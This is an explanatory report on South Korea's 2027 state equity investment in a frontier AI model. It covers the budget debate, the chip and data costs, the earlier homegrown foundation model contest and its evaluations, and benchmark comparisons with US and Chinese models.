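# South Korea's 4.7 trillion won state-backed frontier AI project

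## What South Korea decided, and the background needed to follow it

South Korea's frontier AI project is a government program to build an AI model that can compete with the most capable in the world. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) plans to invest about 4.7 trillion won (US$3.5 billion) in it in 2027, mostly for chips. The state will receive equity, or an ownership share, in return for its money, and private investors must also contribute capital. The ministry will use an open tender to choose the lead developer, the company or group of companies that builds the model. It intends to choose in February 2027 and start work in March. The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December 2026.

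A frontier model here means one of the most capable AI models in the world at a given time. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and it may be far less capable than a frontier model. Since 2025 the ministry has run an elimination contest to develop a homegrown foundation model, and that contest continues alongside the new project.

### From the budget proposal to the vote

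The project changed as the government made it public. On 1 September 2026 the cabinet approved the 2027 budget proposal, and the ministry published its part of the budget. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, a report on the news site iNews24, described large sums for chips and data and a plan to go beyond the contest and compete with global frontier models. The report did not mention an ownership share. The ministry was then still considering how to connect the new effort to the contest.

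The equity plan became public a week later, on 8 September. According to 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026), the government would invest 4.7 trillion won through the Future Response Fund, a state fund that did not yet exist. That evening, The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026), a Yonhap news agency story, described the money as part of the ministry's AI budget and cited an official who said the details were still undecided.

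Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung gave a fuller account at a press briefing on Friday, 2 October. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reported the briefing in The Korea Times the following Monday. Ryu said the government would pick companies through open applications and had chosen equity so that the public could share in any returns. One option was a special purpose company (SPC), which is created for a single project. Ryu traced the change of scale to April, when the US developer Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model. Officials and Korean companies concluded that competition had entered a different phase. The ministry then asked the companies in the contest whether more chips for each of them would be enough. They answered that competing at the frontier would take something like the pooled effort now planned.

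On 6 October, during the National Assembly's annual audits, in which committees question ministries, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha asked who had decided on the project, and where, and demanded the meeting records. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister who heads the science ministry, replied that the proposal was his own and that the budget authorities and the presidential office had discussed it. He added that some minutes were unfinished because the work was still at the idea stage. The exchange appears in 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*.

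At a second hearing, on 23 October, Bae disclosed that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two finalists, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. The contest gives each company roughly 1,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, while the frontier project would supply 10,000 or more. Bae feared that such a large increase would look like favoritism toward particular firms, so the ministry switched to a separate tender and chose to take equity instead of giving a grant, which buys no ownership share. Bae had still not decided whether to set up an SPC.

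Park also complained that the ministry would not release the draft budget it had reportedly sent to the budget authorities on 29 May. Bae said those authorities objected to publishing the draft, but that lawmakers could inspect it. If the draft already included the frontier project, planning began at least three months before the public heard of it.

President Lee Jae Myung presented the budget to the Assembly on 2 November and called a Korean frontier model a national strategic asset (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, The Next Web). The dispute that followed was mostly about the Future Response Fund as a whole. The main opposition party, the People Power Party, argued that the fund would give the government more discretion and the Assembly less control, reduce transfers to local governments and put new spending ahead of debt repayment. The parties reached a compromise on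 the morning of 2 December, the legal deadline. It kept the fund but cut the share of its spending that the government may alter without a vote from 30% to 20%, and it allowed spare money in the fund to go toward redeeming government bonds (조, 2026, *내년 예산 '극적 합의'…여야, '미래대응기금 벽' 어떻게 넘었나*).

The Assembly then passed a budget of 825 trillion won by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). Members were voting on the whole budget, so the result is weak evidence of support for the frontier project itself.

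### What the money covers

The September proposal contained three relevant budget lines. The largest, 3.85 trillion won, pays for 10,000 GPUs of the Vera Rubin class, Nvidia's next chip generation. Another 800 billion won pays for about one trillion tokens of high-quality data (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). A program to train AI specialists receives 25 billion won. The total is 4.675 trillion won, of which 82% goes to the chips and about 0.5% to the training program.

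Money Today's *[Exclusive] Next-generation chip 'Rubin' keeps getting more expensive* (2026) reported that the government budgeted 27.5 billion won per rack, the cabinet in which Nvidia delivers these chips. A standard Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, so 10,000 GPUs need about 139 racks. At the budgeted price, 140 racks cost exactly 3.85 trillion won, the amount set aside for chips, so the ministry very likely calculated its figure this way. If so, the chip budget leaves no room for price rises, or for buildings or electricity beyond whatever the rack price includes.

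How large the project looks depends on which total it is compared with. The figures below come from the September proposal. The figure for all government AI spending is calculated from the ministry's statement that its own 9.42 trillion won was 57% of the total.

| Budget for 2027, as proposed | Trillion won | Share taken by the three frontier lines |
|---|---|---|
| All government spending | 820.9 | 0.6% |
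| All government AI spending | about 16.5 | 28% |
| Science ministry's AI budget | 9.42 | 50% |
| Ministry's line for top-tier models and technology | 5.59 | 84% |

Half of the ministry's AI budget therefore goes to one effort, in a year when that budget grows by 84%. According to *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding* (Yoo, 2026), AI funding across the whole government rises by 67%, which implies a base of just under 10 trillion won in 2026.

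President Lee's speech gave a larger figure, 21.3 trillion won, which also covers semiconductors, AI data centers and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The 4.7 trillion won is probably part of that sum, although Stan calls it separate. The Korea Herald places the project inside the ministry's AI budget, and Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) describes 12 trillion of the 21.3 trillion won as money for public AI and proprietary models, the category where a project of this kind belongs. Adding the two figures would probably count the same money twice.

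*내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조원...AI･첨단과학기술 본격 투자* (연, 2026) gives 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent in the approved budget. This is probably 4.675 trillion with the last digits dropped, as is common in Korean reports, rather than a cut by the Assembly. Park had already used the 4.6 trillion figure on 6 October, eight weeks before the vote. The ministry's AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion won, and its total budget rose by 81.5 billion won during the Assembly's review. A small cut remains possible, since no report of the vote gives the project's budget lines to the nearest billion won. Even if 4.6 trillion was rounded in the usual way, the cut cannot exceed 125 billion won, less than 3% of the project.

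In the briefing, Vice Minister Ryu named only chips and data as parts of the 4.7 trillion won. Those two items total 4.65 trillion won, which also rounds to 4.7 trillion, so the training program for specialists may be outside the equity investment.

The money very probably comes from the Future Response Fund, though accounts of the final budget do not name the fund as the source of the frontier AI lines. KDI's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026), an official economic policy magazine, defines it as a fund that collects the extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom and spends it on long-term investment, unlike an ordinary budget, which runs out each year. 이데일리 reported in September that the equity investment was tied to this fund. 임 and 이 (2026), in *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다*, found 4.28 trillion won for AI computing in the fund's proposed spending, which is double the 2026 amount and enough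 to cover the whole GPU purchase. In the approved budget, the ministry draws 8.3 trillion won from the fund. The Korea Herald instead described an "independent fund" that the ministry would form, which may be a loose description of the same fund or of a vehicle that will hold the shares.

The Assembly reduced the fund's project spending for 2027 from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, mostly by moving projects to other accounts. 임 (2026) reports in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* that eleven projects worth 6.9 trillion won were moved. Those the article lists are child, birth and marriage allowances, rental housing for young people and the relocation of public agencies, none of which concerns AI. The article also includes a National Assembly Budget Office forecast that matters more for the AI project's later years. The office expects tax revenue above the long-run trend in 2027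 and 2028 but not in 2029 or 2030. A second large investment at the end of the decade would therefore have to come out of the fund's reserves or compete with everything else in the budget.

### How a large model is made

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Software first splits text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The model then takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers find useful values for the parameters in two stages.

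The first is pretraining. The developer starts from random parameters and runs enormous quantities of text through the model. At each position the training software compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and it averages the errors over all T tokens in a batch:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(actual token | the tokens before it)

A prediction adds nothing to L if it gave the actual token a probability of 1, and it adds more the lower that probability was. The software then works out which small change to each parameter would lower L, makes all those changes at once and moves on to the next batch. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. It continues text well but does not yet reliably follow instructions.

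Post-training turns this raw model into a usable one. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a grader scores the attempts. The software then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and long software tasks comes from this stage, which now uses a large share of the leading laboratories' computing power.

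Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, leaves the parameters unchanged. The model produces one token at a time and repeats most of the calculation for each, so the computing needed grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. The ministry's budget also includes a public chatbot service, for which the ministry expects to rent about 2,000 of Nvidia's older B200 chips, Seo reports. It estimates that these can handle 10 million users a day.

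All three activities depend on GPUs because the work consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do thousands of these calculations at once. No single chip can hold or train a frontier model, so developers link thousands of chips together, and the speed of the connections matters nearly as much as the speed of the chips.

The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining a simple estimate works well:

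training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make the prediction and about four more to calculate the corrections. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the estimate counts only the parameters used. With more chips, a developer can train a larger model, use more data or finish sooner.

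The ministry's data budget is 800 billion won for one trillion tokens. That is a small amount of text for pretraining. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model in 2024. The price is 0.8 won per token, or 800,000 won per million tokens, which is about the length of eight or nine novels. At that price, the purchase makes sense as selected material to supplement a much larger body of ordinary text, or for post-training.

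A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and train them further, and the developer cannot take them back. People often call such models open source, although the training data and code usually remain private. The leading Chinese models, which Nam names as the project's yardstick, are open-weight, so any Korean company can download one and pay only for post-training. A model built from scratch starts from random weights instead of another developer's.

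## The contest for a homegrown model that came first

The ministry launched the foundation model contest, known in Korean as Dokpamo, in June 2025. The ministry wanted a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The state supplies several teams with chips and data, compares their models about every six months and drops the weakest.

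According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, fifteen consortiums applied and ten passed a document review. On 4 August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company; SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator; LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory; NC AI, which comes from the games company NCSoft; and Upstage, the only startup leading a winning team. Kakao, KT and Motif Technologies, a small AI developer, were among those eliminated at this stage.

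The support was modest compared with that for the frontier project. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams* reported that LG, NC AI and Upstage could each have 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud received none that year because the ministry had picked them to rent chips to the program. The ministry also planned to buy 10 billion won of data for all five teams and to give each team 2.8 billion won for its own datasets. Only Upstage asked for help hiring researchers from abroad.

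### The first evaluation

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. A model could earn up to 100 points: 40 from benchmarks (standard sets of tests), 35 from ten outside experts and 25 from 49 professional users, including heads of AI startups. The experts read the teams' technical reports and also the logs from their training runs, which help show whether a team did the training itself.

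LG came first or joint first in every part for which Digital Today reported a top score. It received 31.6 of the 35 expert points and all 25 user points, and its published scores add up to 90.2. The ministry did not publish totals for the other teams.

The government had planned to drop one team but dropped two, NC AI and Naver Cloud. NC AI had the lowest total score. Naver Cloud placed in the top four but failed a separate test of whether its model was independent.

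### What counts as from scratch

The contest notice defined an independent model as one that a Korean team develops from design through pretraining, rather than adapting a foreign model. The ministry applied this definition through technical, policy and ethical requirements. Under the technical requirement, a team may borrow an open-source design but must reset the weights and train them itself. The policy requirement is that the team can keep developing and running the model without interference from abroad. The ethical requirement is that the team respects licenses and credits the work it builds on.

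Naver's consortium was building a single model for text, images, audio and video. Such a model usually has encoders, smaller networks that turn pictures or sound into numbers the language model can process. Naver took the weights of its video and audio encoders from an existing open model and disclosed this in its technical report. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reproduced the briefing, at which Ryu said that outside encoders were common in the field. He objected that Naver had kept the weights frozen, meaning it used them without training them further.

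Naver replied that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system. The evaluation was over by then, and the ministry did not take the reply into account. Ryu said the company had not asked about encoders beforehand. The test Naver failed was pass-or-fail, but on the same day Ryu promised more specific standards for the next stage, including scores that would vary with how much of the training a team had done itself.

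Critics had also faulted how Upstage and SK Telecom credited other developers' work. The ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming that did not justify elimination. It said all the remaining teams had designed their models and trained the weights themselves.

The second round of models tested the rule in a different way. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Upstage copied 5.69 billion parameters, 2.3% of its new model, from its own earlier one and started the rest at random. In a trial on a somewhat smaller model, the copied weights let training reach a given error after 12.6 billion tokens instead of 21.5 billion. Both amounts are less than 0.2% of the about 12 trillion tokens used in the full run, so the copying may have made little difference to the finished model.

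LG went further by enlarging its trained first model in depth and width and then continuing training, a method called upcycling, according to LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, the page that accompanies the model. The ministry passed both teams in August, although a rule that every model must start from reset weights would exclude them if read literally. In practice, the rule seems to allow a team's own weights but not another developer's.

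Foreign work can still enter through data and design. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom generated part of its training text with its own models and "stronger open-source models", and its largest single source of English text was a collection published by Nvidia. The model's method for handling long texts comes from DeepSeek. None of this broke the rules, and developers everywhere borrow in this way. Meeting the from-scratch rule is good evidence that a Korean team can carry out a full training run and controls the resulting model, but much weaker evidence that the team could manage without research published abroad.

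### The empty place and Motif's entry

After eliminating two teams instead of one, the ministry opened a call for a fourth team. Any company could apply, including those just eliminated, and Ryu promised that earlier results would not count against them. The chosen team would get the same chips, data and working time as the others.

Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao all ruled themselves out within days. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) described a widespread view in the industry that a second attempt offered little benefit for the risk. Motif, which the ministry had rejected the previous August, took the place.

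### The models

All the models in the table below are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their parameters sit in parallel blocks, called experts. For each token, a small routing network selects eight experts from a pool of between 128 and 384, depending on the model, and one more expert is always on. The total number of parameters limits how much a model can store, while the number active for each token largely determines how much computation is needed to train and run it.

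| Model | Developer | Released (2026) | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Training tokens (trillion) | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | January | 236 | 23 | 11 | 1.5 |
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom | January | 519 | 33 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Solar Open | Upstage | January | 102 | 12 | 20 | 1.4 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | July | 750 | 37 | – | – |
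| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | July | 250 | 15 | 12 | 1.1 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | August | 688 | 33 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Motif 3 | Motif | August | 314 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 1.0 |

The last column gives the number of operations, calculated as six per active parameter per token. For the first K-EXAONE, this matches the 1.52 × 10²⁴ FLOP in LG's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026). LG's page for K-EXAONE 2.0 does not list a token count.

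LG's earlier models had only tens of billions of parameters, which the company attributed to Korea's shortage of data centers and chips. In the first K-EXAONE, three out of four layers use only the 128 most recent tokens and the fourth uses the whole text, which saves memory on long documents. LG also used material from a public data agency under the science ministry to train the model to follow instructions. The second model is more than three times as large. Kim (2026) reported in *Top AAII Motif Eliminated* that Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of the laboratory, said small models alone could not close the gap with global technology companies.

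SK Telecom built A.X K1 in about four months. It planned to use 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for 75 days and later expanded to 1,536 chips, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). For A.X K2, it planned to use 512 of the newer B200 chips for about 70 days. A.X K2 has more parameters but was trained on less text. SK Telecom reports gains of more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks, which it attributes mainly to better data selection. When A.X K2 processes a long text, a small component selects the 2,048 earlier positions most relevant to each token, and the model uses only those. At the model's full trained length of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6% of the text.

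Upstage trained its first model on 20 trillion tokens, 4.5 trillion of which it generated because good Korean text is scarce, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). For Solar Open 2, it filtered a pool of the same size down to 10 trillion tokens for the main stage of training. About 60% of those tokens are synthetic, and more than 80% are English. The Korean emphasis is clearer in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Upstage found that global models' tokenizers need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as its own for the same Korean text. Because computing cost rises with the number of tokens, this could make the model noticeably cheaper to run in Korean.

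Motif made the most original design choices. Attention is the step in which a model weighs earlier tokens by their relevance to the next one. Motif's version calculates two sets of weights and subtracts one from the other to cancel out attention paid to irrelevant text. Motif combined this with a DeepSeek technique that compresses what the model must keep in memory. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that in trials with models of about 10 billion parameters, the combination reached the same error as the DeepSeek technique alone with 9.2% fewer tokens. Motif then trained seven specialist versions for subjects such as coding and reasoning, and had a single model learn from all of them. Upstage did the same with twelve specialist versions.

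### The August 2026 evaluation

The ministry changed the scoring for the second stage. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 now came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score for coding, scientific reasoning and agent work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out with software tools). The other 15 came from tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA) in areas such as mathematics, Korean and safety. The ten experts' scores still counted for 35 points. Of the 25 user points, 15 came from the professionals and 10 from a new public panel of 185 respondents.

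On 18 August, Ryu announced that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage had advanced and Motif had been eliminated. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported the ministry's reasons. Upstage had connected its model to the web portal Daum and run it on chips from the Korean company FuriosaAI. SK Telecom did well in mathematics and Korean, and had supplied a model for defense use. The ministry also cited LG's ties to international organizations and its attention to safety.

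The result was controversial because Motif had the highest index score, at 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Even 47 was well short of the contest's 95% target. Han and Kim (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, obtained Motif's full results. The last column below is calculated from those results and the ministry's published four-team averages.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Motif | Average of the other three |
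|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 | 8.7 |
| NIA tests | 15 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| Users | 25 | 14.1 | 18.8 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | about 70 |

Motif gained about three points on the index but lost nearly five with the users. The largest part of that loss came from the 49 professionals, who gave Motif 8.4 points and SK Telecom, their favorite, 11.6.

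Han and Kim pointed to the ministry's conversion of the index score into a percentage of 25 points, which shrank the 16-point gap between Motif and LG to four. No model comes near 100 on this index. If the ministry had instead given full marks to the best model at the time, which scored 63, Motif would have gained about 1.9 points on the average of the other three teams but would still have trailed that average by about 2.3. Without the teams' totals, it is impossible to tell whether Motif would have overtaken the weakest of the three, though Ryu said that only slight differences separated the teams.

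The four models' index scores also fell as active parameters rose, from Motif 3, with the fewest parameters and the highest score, to K-EXAONE 2.0, with the most parameters and the lowest score. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and LG had enlarged its model partly to learn how to train at that scale. Still, the quality of data and post-training probably mattered more than size at this level of computing, which is a reason for caution about a frontier project that spends 82% of its budget on chips.

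Motif said it had proved that Korea could reach the global frontier on technical ability alone. It objected to the result, but the ministry had rejected the objection by 11 September and said it would give its specific reasons later, according to a headline on the technology news site ZDNet Korea.

### Complaints about the format

A company that loses the contest can look technically weak to customers and investors, even if it lost on a narrow point. An industry official told Nam that people had worried about this from the beginning. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao refused to apply again, which is the best evidence that the companies took the risk seriously.

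The ministry accepted the point and in August withheld even the names of the top scorers, arguing that publishing them in January had raised the winners' reputations by more than their scores justified and had risked stigmatizing the rest. Critics replied that a publicly funded contest should publish its results. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) reported that two days later the ministry released the top score in each category. The ministry insisted that the contest was not meant as a simple ranking or a way to eliminate teams, and it still withheld the totals and the overall ranking, so only the losing team's full scores are public.

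The technical reports support the companies' view that reaching the frontier requires pooling resources. SK Telecom had collected about 16.2 trillion tokens for A.X K2 but used roughly half, because it lacked the chips and time to train on more. By the estimates above, training A.X K2, Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, compared with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek's V3 alone in 2024.

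The ministry's first response was to raise each team's allocation from 768 B200 chips in the second stage to about 1,000 in the third, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation*. Renting them costs about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won in all. By October, Ryu was saying that 1,000 chips per team could not keep a Korean model close to the frontier, according to 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*. Pooling the three teams' chips would not have solved the problem either, since the total would be about 3,000, less than a third of what the frontier project plans to buy.

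In August, Bae himself described the evaluation system as "lagging behind global standards". Han and Kim noted that 60 of the 100 points depended heavily on the judgment of experts and users, and reported calls for the ministry to publish its detailed criteria and conversion formulas. User ratings make some sense in a program meant to put Korean models to work in industry, since benchmarks can miss whether people find a model useful. But a panel of 49 people is small for a decision this close.

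Ryu's general defense is that the contest's target has always moved, so the ministry has to adjust the goals and tests at each stage. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, was unconvinced. He wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

### Where the third stage stands

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are now competing for two places. Reports differ on when the stage ends because the schedule has moved. In January the ministry expected to have its two finalists by the end of 2026, and articles as late as August repeated that date. On 2 October, Ryu said that the stage had begun in September, that the teams would work until the end of January 2027, and that the ministry expected to complete the evaluation in mid-February. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) also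 gives February.

The delay probably began earlier in the contest. The ministry had scheduled the first evaluation for December 2025 but announced the results in January. At six-month intervals, the second results would have come in July, but they came in mid-August, and six months after that is February.

In early October, about a month into the stage, the ministry was still discussing the criteria with the three teams, including how to fix the weaknesses that critics had found in the August evaluation. Ryu said that once the criteria were final, each company would sign a statement confirming that it understood them.

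## What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model ranks among the best of its time, so it can lose that status without changing if enough better models appear. Korean definitions also tie the term to the current state of AI. In 이 (2026), in *[이성엽의 IT프리즘] 국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분*, Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeob describes frontier AI as the best-performing and most widely useful AI of its day. Bae called it high-performance AI at the leading edge of current technology and said Korea should prepare for the possibility of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as reported by 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “프런티어 AI, 초지능 발전 역량 확보 차원*.

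The standard for a frontier model changes quickly. In July 2025 Upstage announced that its Solar Pro 2 was the only Korean model the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had selected as a frontier model, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Registered as a Global Frontier Model by Artificial Analysis... First in Korea*. The number of laboratories with a model scoring above 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from two in early June 2026 to six by mid-July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

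### The targets officials have named

The ministry has named three performance targets since 2025. The first two were for the foundation model contest, and the third is for the frontier project.

The contest's original target was 95% of the leading models' performance. The target covers areas including mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and agent work, according to Lee Seong-yeob's column.

On 16 July 2026 the ministry presented its plan for the second half of the year to President Lee. The ministry promised a homegrown model at the level of the global top ten, according to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부, 글로벌 최상위 '독자 AI 모델' 승부수…550조 AIDC 투자 뒷받침*. The Korean phrase *10위권* usually means "within the top ten" but can also mean "around tenth".

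A rank also depends on which models are compared. In January LG's K-EXAONE ranked seventh in the world among open-weight models, The Korea Times (2026) reported, but The Asia Business Daily's headline, *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally*, omitted the limit to open-weight models. In August the business daily Edaily reported that Motif 3 placed tenth with a score of 47. At least a dozen foreign models scored above 50 that month, so the list must have left some out, perhaps by counting each developer only once.

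Ryu gave the third target on 2 October, when a reporter asked whether the frontier project was aiming too high. He said it was unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies with enormous capital. With the state's money and matching private funds, he said, Korea could aim for a model close behind China's open models and China's top models, 안 reports. Those two groups are the same target only as long as Chinese developers release their best models openly.

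Other accounts of the project describe a more ambitious goal. 박 (2026), in *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*, put "surpassing China" in the headline and said the goal was to beat the open models of Moonshot AI and Alibaba. 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes a model with world-leading performance. Some of this ambition came from the government. Four days after Ryu's briefing, Bae wrote of securing reasoning and problem-solving at the world's highest level. On 18 November Um Yeol, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, called this the last chance to stand shoulder to shoulder with the United States and China. His remark became the headline of 안 (2026), in *[K-AI 이노베이터] 엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임*.

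Ryu's version is the best guide to what the ministry expects, since he was answering a direct question about feasibility and had no reason to understate the goal. It also means the two programs have similar goals. Bae told the Assembly on 6 October that the contest's models should come closer to the open-weight models used around the world, and the strongest of those are Chinese.

### Why 95% depends on the test

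A percentage of another model's performance is meaningless without a specified test and scoring method. Upstage's own results illustrate the problem. Its *Solar Open 2 250B* compares Solar Open 2 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has much harder expert questions. The last row gives both models' August scores on the Artificial Analysis index.

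| Test | Solar Open 2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Solar's score as a share of DeepSeek's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.2 | 85.9 | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | 86.3 | 88.9 | 97% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 28.8 | 32.3 | 89% |
| Artificial Analysis index | 37 | 52 | 71% |

Solar Open 2 passes a 95% test on the first two rows and fails it on the others. Most strong models already score close to the practical maximum on MMLU-Pro. All six models in Upstage's comparison score between 79 and 86 on it, but between 11 and 32 on Humanity's Last Exam. Part of the gap in the last row comes from DeepSeek's 31 July update, which improved the model's agent work.

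On GPQA Diamond, Solar Open 2 gets 13.7% of the questions wrong and DeepSeek V4 Flash gets 11.1% wrong, so Solar makes about 23% more mistakes even though its score is 97% of DeepSeek's.

A benchmark's scoring rule can matter as much as its questions. GDP.pdf tests models on 100 tasks based on long professional documents, with 1,275 grading criteria, an average of 12.75 per task. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2% in early September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Motif 3 scored 5%, according to *Motif 3*, a page on which the vendor Opper relays Artificial Analysis' results. Under this rule, Motif 3's score is about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's.

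Suppose instead that each model meets any single criterion with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of passing a whole task is then

P(pass) = p^12.75

Solving for p gives about 0.92 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.79 for Motif 3, so the Korean model reaches 86% of the leader's performance when the same test is scored by criterion. These figures are rough because real criteria differ in difficulty and are not independent, but they show how scoring single criteria instead of whole tasks could make a very large gap look much smaller. A customer who needs a finished report without errors will care more about the whole-task figure of 15%.

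### Where Korean models stand

The Artificial Analysis index is a sensible measure to use here because the contest, the ministry and the companies all cite it. The scores below are from the version in use in August 2026, except Kimi K3's, which dates from July, before a revision raised scores slightly. The American score comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the DeepSeek and Qwen scores come from the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026).

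| Model | Developer | Country | Score | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | US | 63 | 6 August |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 57 | 17 July |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | China | 53 | 17 August |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | China | 52 | 17 August |
| Motif 3 | Motif | South Korea | 47 | 13 August |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage | South Korea | 42 | 12 August |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | South Korea | 37 | 13 August |
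| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | South Korea | 35 | 13 August |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | South Korea | 31 | 13 August |

Solar Pro 4 is a closed model that Upstage sells alongside its contest entry. The Qwen model is the most awkward comparison for Korea, because it beat Motif 3 with less than a tenth of the total parameters.

In his November talk, Um said the best models scored 63 for the United States, 60 for China and 47 for Korea. In August, Artificial Analysis had called Korea "a clear third", according to Edaily. Um's scores are consistent with that ranking, but they put Korea 13 points behind China. Um acknowledged that the gap with the top models persists.

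Ninety-five percent of the leading score of 63 is about 60, which is also the best Chinese score. Unless "close behind" allows for a gap of many points, Ryu's October target was almost the same in August as the contest's original one, though it sounds more modest. A place in the top ten was easier and required a score of at least 52. Motif 3, with 75% of the leader's score, missed all three targets.

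Um's figures were already old when he gave them. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had overtaken Claude Opus 5. That month, the two leaders scored 53 and Opus 5 scored 51 on a harder version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, led the open-weight group, and the next three scored 42, 40 and 36.

Artificial Analysis makes the index harder as models improve, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Solar Pro 4 scored 42 in August and 27 on an intermediate version. By late November it scored 14, compared with a median of 21 for models at a similar price, according to Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4*. The harder tests account for most of the drop, but the model's relative position also seems to have slipped. In August it tied with Inkling, a model from the American startup Thinking Machines, and in November a smaller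 successor, Inkling 2 Mini, scored 20.

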